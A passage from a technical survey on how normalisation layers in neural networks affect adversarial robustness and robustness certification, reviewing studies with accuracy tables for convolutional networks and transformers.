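The matrix in front of δ is the layer's Jacobian. Its second term removes any part of δ that shifts all the features equally, and its third removes any part that stretches or squeezes them about their mean. The Jacobian multiplies the rest of δ by 1/σ, so two of its singular values are zero and the other n − 2 equal 1/σ.

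For the features (1, 2, 3), the standard deviation σ is 0.816 and the gain, 1/σ, is 1.22. Adding 5 to every feature or doubling them all leaves the output unchanged. The features (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) give the same output, but their gain is 122. In practice, layer normalisation divides by √(σ² + c), often with c = 0.00001. This lowers the second gain to 114 and caps the gain for any input at 1/√c, or about 316. That cap is too high to be a useful bound, because multiplying it across ten layers gives 10²⁵.

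RMS normalisation removes only changes of scale. Its Jacobian is (1/r)(I − zzᵀ/n), where r is the root mean square of y and z is now y/r. For (101, 102, 103), layer normalisation still has a gain of 1.22 because the spread is unchanged, while RMS normalisation has a gain of about 0.01.

Layer normalisation can thus cancel one perturbation and amplify another. But a high gain is harmless in some positions, such as directly before a linear classifier with no bias term when β is zero. Dividing by σ then multiplies every class score by the same positive number, so it affects neither the predicted class nor the smallest change to the features that would alter it.

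The gain matters when the network combines vectors with different values of σ. Suppose the next layer adds the normalised vectors of two tokens, (1, 2, 3) and (0.01, 0.02, 0.03). If an attacker moves the first token by 0.001 in the direction that the layer doesn't cancel, the sum moves by 0.0012. The same change to the second token moves the sum by about 0.12. An attacker could get this larger effect by perturbing a patch of plain background, whose features hardly vary.

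Batch normalisation can be folded into the preceding weights at test time because its σ is the same for every input. Layer normalisation's mean subtraction can also be folded in, since it multiplies the features by the fixed matrix I − **11**ᵀ/n. Its division by σ can't be folded in because σ depends on the input, so there is no folded matrix whose singular values a designer could clip. Shrinking the preceding weights doesn't help either, because dividing by σ cancels the change in scale, as it does in batch normalisation.

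### Statistics that link distant parts of an image

The Jacobian also connects every feature to all the others that share its statistics. In a convolutional network, those features can lie at opposite ends of the image, far outside the neighbourhood that a single filter covers.

Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Spooky Action at a Distance* that networks learn to use this connection. They gave a one-dimensional convolutional network a sequence of 600 random numbers and trained it to output each number's position in the sequence. Without normalisers, information could travel at most 64 positions, so the network could locate only the numbers near the two ends. With instance normalisation, it located all 600. Group normalisation also worked, and worked better with more groups. Batch normalisation worked when the batches were small, but only with the batch's own statistics, because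 stored statistics remove the connection.

They didn't test any attacks, but the formula suggests how an attacker might exploit the link. Suppose a channel has 1,024 positions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker raises one value from 0 to 100. The standard deviation rises to about 3.3, so instance normalisation shrinks the variation at every other position to less than a third. This would matter most for attacks confined to one patch of the image. It matters less in transformers, where layer normalisation doesn't pool across tokens and the attention layers already pass information between them.

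### Normalisers after ordinary training

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, compared convolutional networks without normalisation and with each of four kinds of normaliser. They trained on clean images and attacked with 20 steps of PGD under an l2 budget of 0.25. Spread evenly, this budget changes each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by about one level out of 255. Each table cell gives accuracy without an attack, then under attack.

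| Data | Network | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VGG11 | 95.42 / 63.91 | 96.27 / 51.22 | 96.29 / 56.77 | 96.30 / 56.37 | 95.89 / 45.82 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 95.76 / 62.24 | 96.43 / 52.90 | 96.18 / 59.55 | 96.21 / 59.50 | 96.64 / 47.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 90.06 / 51.30 | 92.48 / 39.31 | 90.54 / 42.41 | 90.68 / 39.43 | 88.42 / 31.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 91.89 / 34.02 | 93.70 / 28.61 | 92.51 / 28.92 | 92.83 / 26.73 | 90.73 / 13.44 |
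| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 92.15 / 29.24 | 95.60 / 9.15 | 90.37 / 7.24 | 92.61 / 6.43 | 93.40 / 10.80 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 66.51 / 30.44 | 70.50 / 16.79 | 68.36 / 19.72 | 69.02 / 19.76 | 63.14 / 14.29 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 71.60 / 28.00 | 76.54 / 19.50 | 71.08 / 17.38 | 74.69 / 20.34 | 67.97 / 13.65 |

Every normaliser lowered accuracy under attack in all seven comparisons. Layer normalisation lowered it by between 3 and 22 points. It was more robust than batch normalisation on the VGG networks and the ResNet-18, but less robust on both ResNet-50s. Instance normalisation was the least robust in every comparison except the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50.

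For batch normalisation, the result also held under l∞ PGD with a budget of 1/255 and under versions of both attacks that used the Carlini-Wagner loss. That loss avoids the softmax, so large scores are unlikely to explain the difference. On ImageNet, though, the l∞ attacks reduced every network's accuracy to about 2 per cent or less, so removing the normalisers did not make the networks robust.

FGSM gave the opposite ranking. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, VGG16 scored 23.26 per cent without a normaliser and 51.28 per cent with batch normalisation, and the other two networks tested showed the same reversal. Benz and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the gradient changes direction near an image. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a slightly noisy copy, and found that all four normalisers reduced it, which makes a single step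 along the first gradient a poor attack. Even twenty steps without restarts may be too few for the normalised networks, in which case the real gap would be larger than the one in the table.

They suggest that batch normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 on images in which only such features predicted the label. The network began to learn after about 25 epochs with batch normalisation, but never did better than guessing without it. In another test, the robust and non-robust features of each image pointed to different classes. The batch-normalised network learned the robust features first and later switched mainly to the non-robust ones, while the network without normalisers kept using the robust ones.

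These tests make the explanation plausible for batch normalisation but less complete for the other normalisers. Layer normalisation lowered clean accuracy as well as robustness on both ResNet-50s, and instance normalisation did so on four of the seven networks. Adding fragile features to the useful ones they already had can't alone explain the lower clean accuracy, so those networks must also have lost something useful or trained less well under settings chosen for a different design.

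Attack images also transfer better when they are made on networks without normalisers. Benz and colleagues made attack images on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found that 34.2 per cent of them fooled an Inception-v3 network when the ResNet-50 used batch normalisation, compared with 72.1 per cent when it had no normalisers. A tester checking a normalised network for gradient masking could therefore make the attack images on a substitute network without normalisers.

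### Normalisers after adversarial training

Adversarial training largely removes the difference between using batch normalisation and using no normaliser. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5, and report that batch normalisation did not affect robust accuracy. They describe similar trends for layer, instance and group normalisation. They give these results only as curves, measured with ten-step PGD on 1,000 images.

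Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, report a stronger test but include no network without a normaliser. They trained the same convolutional networks with each of five normalisers against ten-step PGD, then attacked them using AutoAttack with an l∞ budget of 8/255. Batch group normalisation, one of the five, pools groups of channels across a batch and uses stored statistics at test time. Each cell again gives accuracy without an attack, then under attack.

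| Data | Network | Batch | Batch group | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 81.84 / 47.69 | 77.28 / 46.12 | 79.81 / 41.48 | 76.69 / 41.83 | 77.07 / 38.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-32 | 85.27 / 52.24 | 83.70 / 51.38 | 83.24 / 46.44 | 83.45 / 47.99 | 84.11 / 46.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.81 / 24.48 | 53.16 / 23.29 | 48.82 / 19.97 | 51.00 / 21.00 | 52.92 / 19.33 |
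| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-32 | 60.11 / 28.36 | 58.54 / 26.92 | 57.09 / 25.71 | 59.08 / 25.78 | 56.71 / 24.25 |

In every row, the two normalisers with stored statistics beat the three that compute statistics from each image. Clean accuracy doesn't explain this. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 with layer normalisation was 2.5 points more accurate on clean images than the one with batch group normalisation, but 4.6 points less accurate under attack. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain it either, since AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points more than 20-step PGD did with every normaliser.

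Per-example statistics may give the attacker another way to influence the features, but nobody has tested this explanation on these networks. The training settings may also favour batch normalisation, because Dong and colleagues used the same initial learning rate and schedule for all five. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille found almost no gap between group and batch normalisation, although their group-normalised network had also trained on clean images.

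### Choosing the normaliser at random

Dong and colleagues focused on whether attacks transfer between normalisers. An adversarially trained network with layer normalisation was 71.29 per cent accurate on images made to attack one with batch normalisation, whereas the networks were around 50 per cent accurate under direct attack. They attribute this difference to the normalisers, but attacks usually lose some strength when transferred between any two separately trained networks. A useful control would have been to transfer attacks between two networks with the same normaliser but different starting weights.

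The Jacobian above implies that per-example normalisation gives smaller gradients than stored statistics do, provided γ, σ and the weights are the same, because it removes the gradient's components along two directions. The effect is small when many features share their statistics. For a gradient in a random direction, removing 2 directions out of 1,024 reduces its squared length by about 0.2 per cent on average, which a modest difference in σ would outweigh.

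Random normalisation aggregation (RNA), a defence built on this idea, keeps two normalisers at each layer and picks one at random every time the network runs. For CIFAR-10, the two are batch and instance normalisation. A ResNet-18 with 20 of these layers has about a million possible combinations, so an attacker who computes a gradient for one combination will almost always face another. Training also uses one combination to generate adversarial examples and another to update the weights.

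RNA's reported accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 65.61 per cent, about 18 points above batch normalisation. But 20-step PGD reduced RNA's accuracy to 60.69 per cent, so the AutoAttack figure must overstate its robustness. DeepFool, which has no fixed budget, left the ordinary batch-normalised network with 0.35 per cent accuracy but RNA with 76.73 per cent. This also suggests an overstatement, because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, and the resulting image no longer fools the network once a different combination of normalisation layers is selected.

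An attacker can use expectation over transformation, which doesn't require trying all million combinations. The main results include no such attack, so the part of RNA's gain that depends on the random choice at test time remains untested.

### Separating the normaliser from the transformer

Benz et al. and Dong et al. tested convolutional networks, where layer normalisation pools statistics across the whole image. Their results don't show its effect in transformers, where it normalises each token separately.

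Comparing a transformer with a convolutional network can't isolate the effect of layer normalisation on robustness. In the ImageNet tests of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the adversarially trained Swin-B, which uses layer normalisation, scored more than 20 points higher under AutoAttack than the ResNet-50s, which use batch normalisation. But the networks also differ in size, use of attention, pretraining and length of training, any of which could account for some of the gap.

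Bhattacharyya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AutoNorm*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained small transformers of one design, either with layer normalisation alone or with a learned blend of layer normalisation and Dynamic Tanh, an existing replacement that computes no statistics:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α is a learned number. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or altered brightness, the blend scored 72.8 per cent and layer normalisation 68.2. It was also 3.4 points ahead on clean images, so most of the difference may be better accuracy in general. The corruptions were not chosen to fool the network, and the experiments listed include no adversarial attack.

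None of these experiments uses AutoAttack or an attack designed for the normaliser to compare two transformers that differ only in their normaliser. Researchers have proposed new normalisers as defences, such as Awais and colleagues' RobustNorm, but nobody seems to have proposed layer normalisation as one.

### Replacements with a bounded gain

The simplest way to make layer normalisation suitable for a proof of robustness is to keep subtracting the mean but stop dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean multiplies the input by the matrix I − **11**ᵀ/n, which has a spectral norm of 1, so it never increases the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation.

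*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) takes this approach with small transformers that classify sentiment. Removing the division made the certified bounds tighter and left clean accuracy comparable. The other layers still loosen the bounds as the network gets deeper. On average, over only ten Yelp reviews, the one-layer model had a certified l2 radius of 0.483 for a change to one word's vector, and the nearest actual word that changed the answer was 1.005 away. With three layers, these distances were 0.072 and 1.090. Tighter bounds also don't mean that the network became harder to fool, because removing the division may only have made the same robustness easier to prove.

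Exact verification is harder still. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) compares a quadratic form of layer normalisation, a linear form and none. Even for a one-layer transformer with the linear form and changes to a single token, the verification problem had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

Centring can also replace batch normalisation in a convolutional network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, with fixed scaling factors added to keep the features from shrinking across layers. The network labelled 92.07 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 94.41 per cent for an unconstrained network of the same design. On a stricter measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes,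 it scored 51.80 against 64.55. The two networks differed in their convolutions as well as their normalisers, so these results don't isolate the effect of centring. This version was also weighted so heavily towards accuracy that it could not certify useful radii, and the certified versions used a different training temperature.

A designer can also leave out only the last normaliser. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) considers a transformer whose final vector r goes straight into a linear layer, so that the score of word t is u_tᵀr + b_t. If an attacker can change each entry of r by up to ε, the lead of the predicted word y over t falls by at most ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁. The certified radius is therefore

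min over t ≠ y of (lead of y over t) / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

If the lead over the only rival is 0.6 and the two weight vectors differ by (1, −2, 0), the radius is 0.6/3 = 0.2. This radius is exact for changes in the final vector, but it does not apply to changes in the input. The paper's alternative is BandNorm, a piecewise-linear normaliser. With BandNorm, the verifier may return no answer when the allowed changes cross from one linear piece into another.

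Dynamic Tanh also has a bounded gain, since its slope never exceeds |α| times the largest |γ|. But tanh flattens out, and once αx exceeds about 9, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(αx) to exactly 1 and its slope to zero. Large features could then mask the gradient, so tests of such a network need an attack that doesn't use gradients.

A transformer with no normalisers has a finite Lipschitz bound only if the designer also controls the weights and the attention layers. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced such a bound throughout training. One of their methods applies two polynomials to the singular values of each weight matrix, first x − ax³ and then x + ax³. With a = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. They also note that LipsFormer, an earlier transformer without layer normalisation,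 may have no finite bound as implemented, because its code sets the stabilising constant to zero in a normaliser inside the attention layers.

The largest models in the study have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. A constrained model matched the ordinary one only when the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The activations in this constrained model were far smaller than its bound might suggest. On one large batch of text, the largest was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

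Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on simpler, fully connected networks for CIFAR-10. They compared two networks with the same clean accuracy of about 45 per cent, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other about 7,619. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the l2 budget grew. However, the two were also trained with different optimisers, and neither was a transformer, so the test doesn't show whether removing layer normalisation makes a transformer harder to attack.
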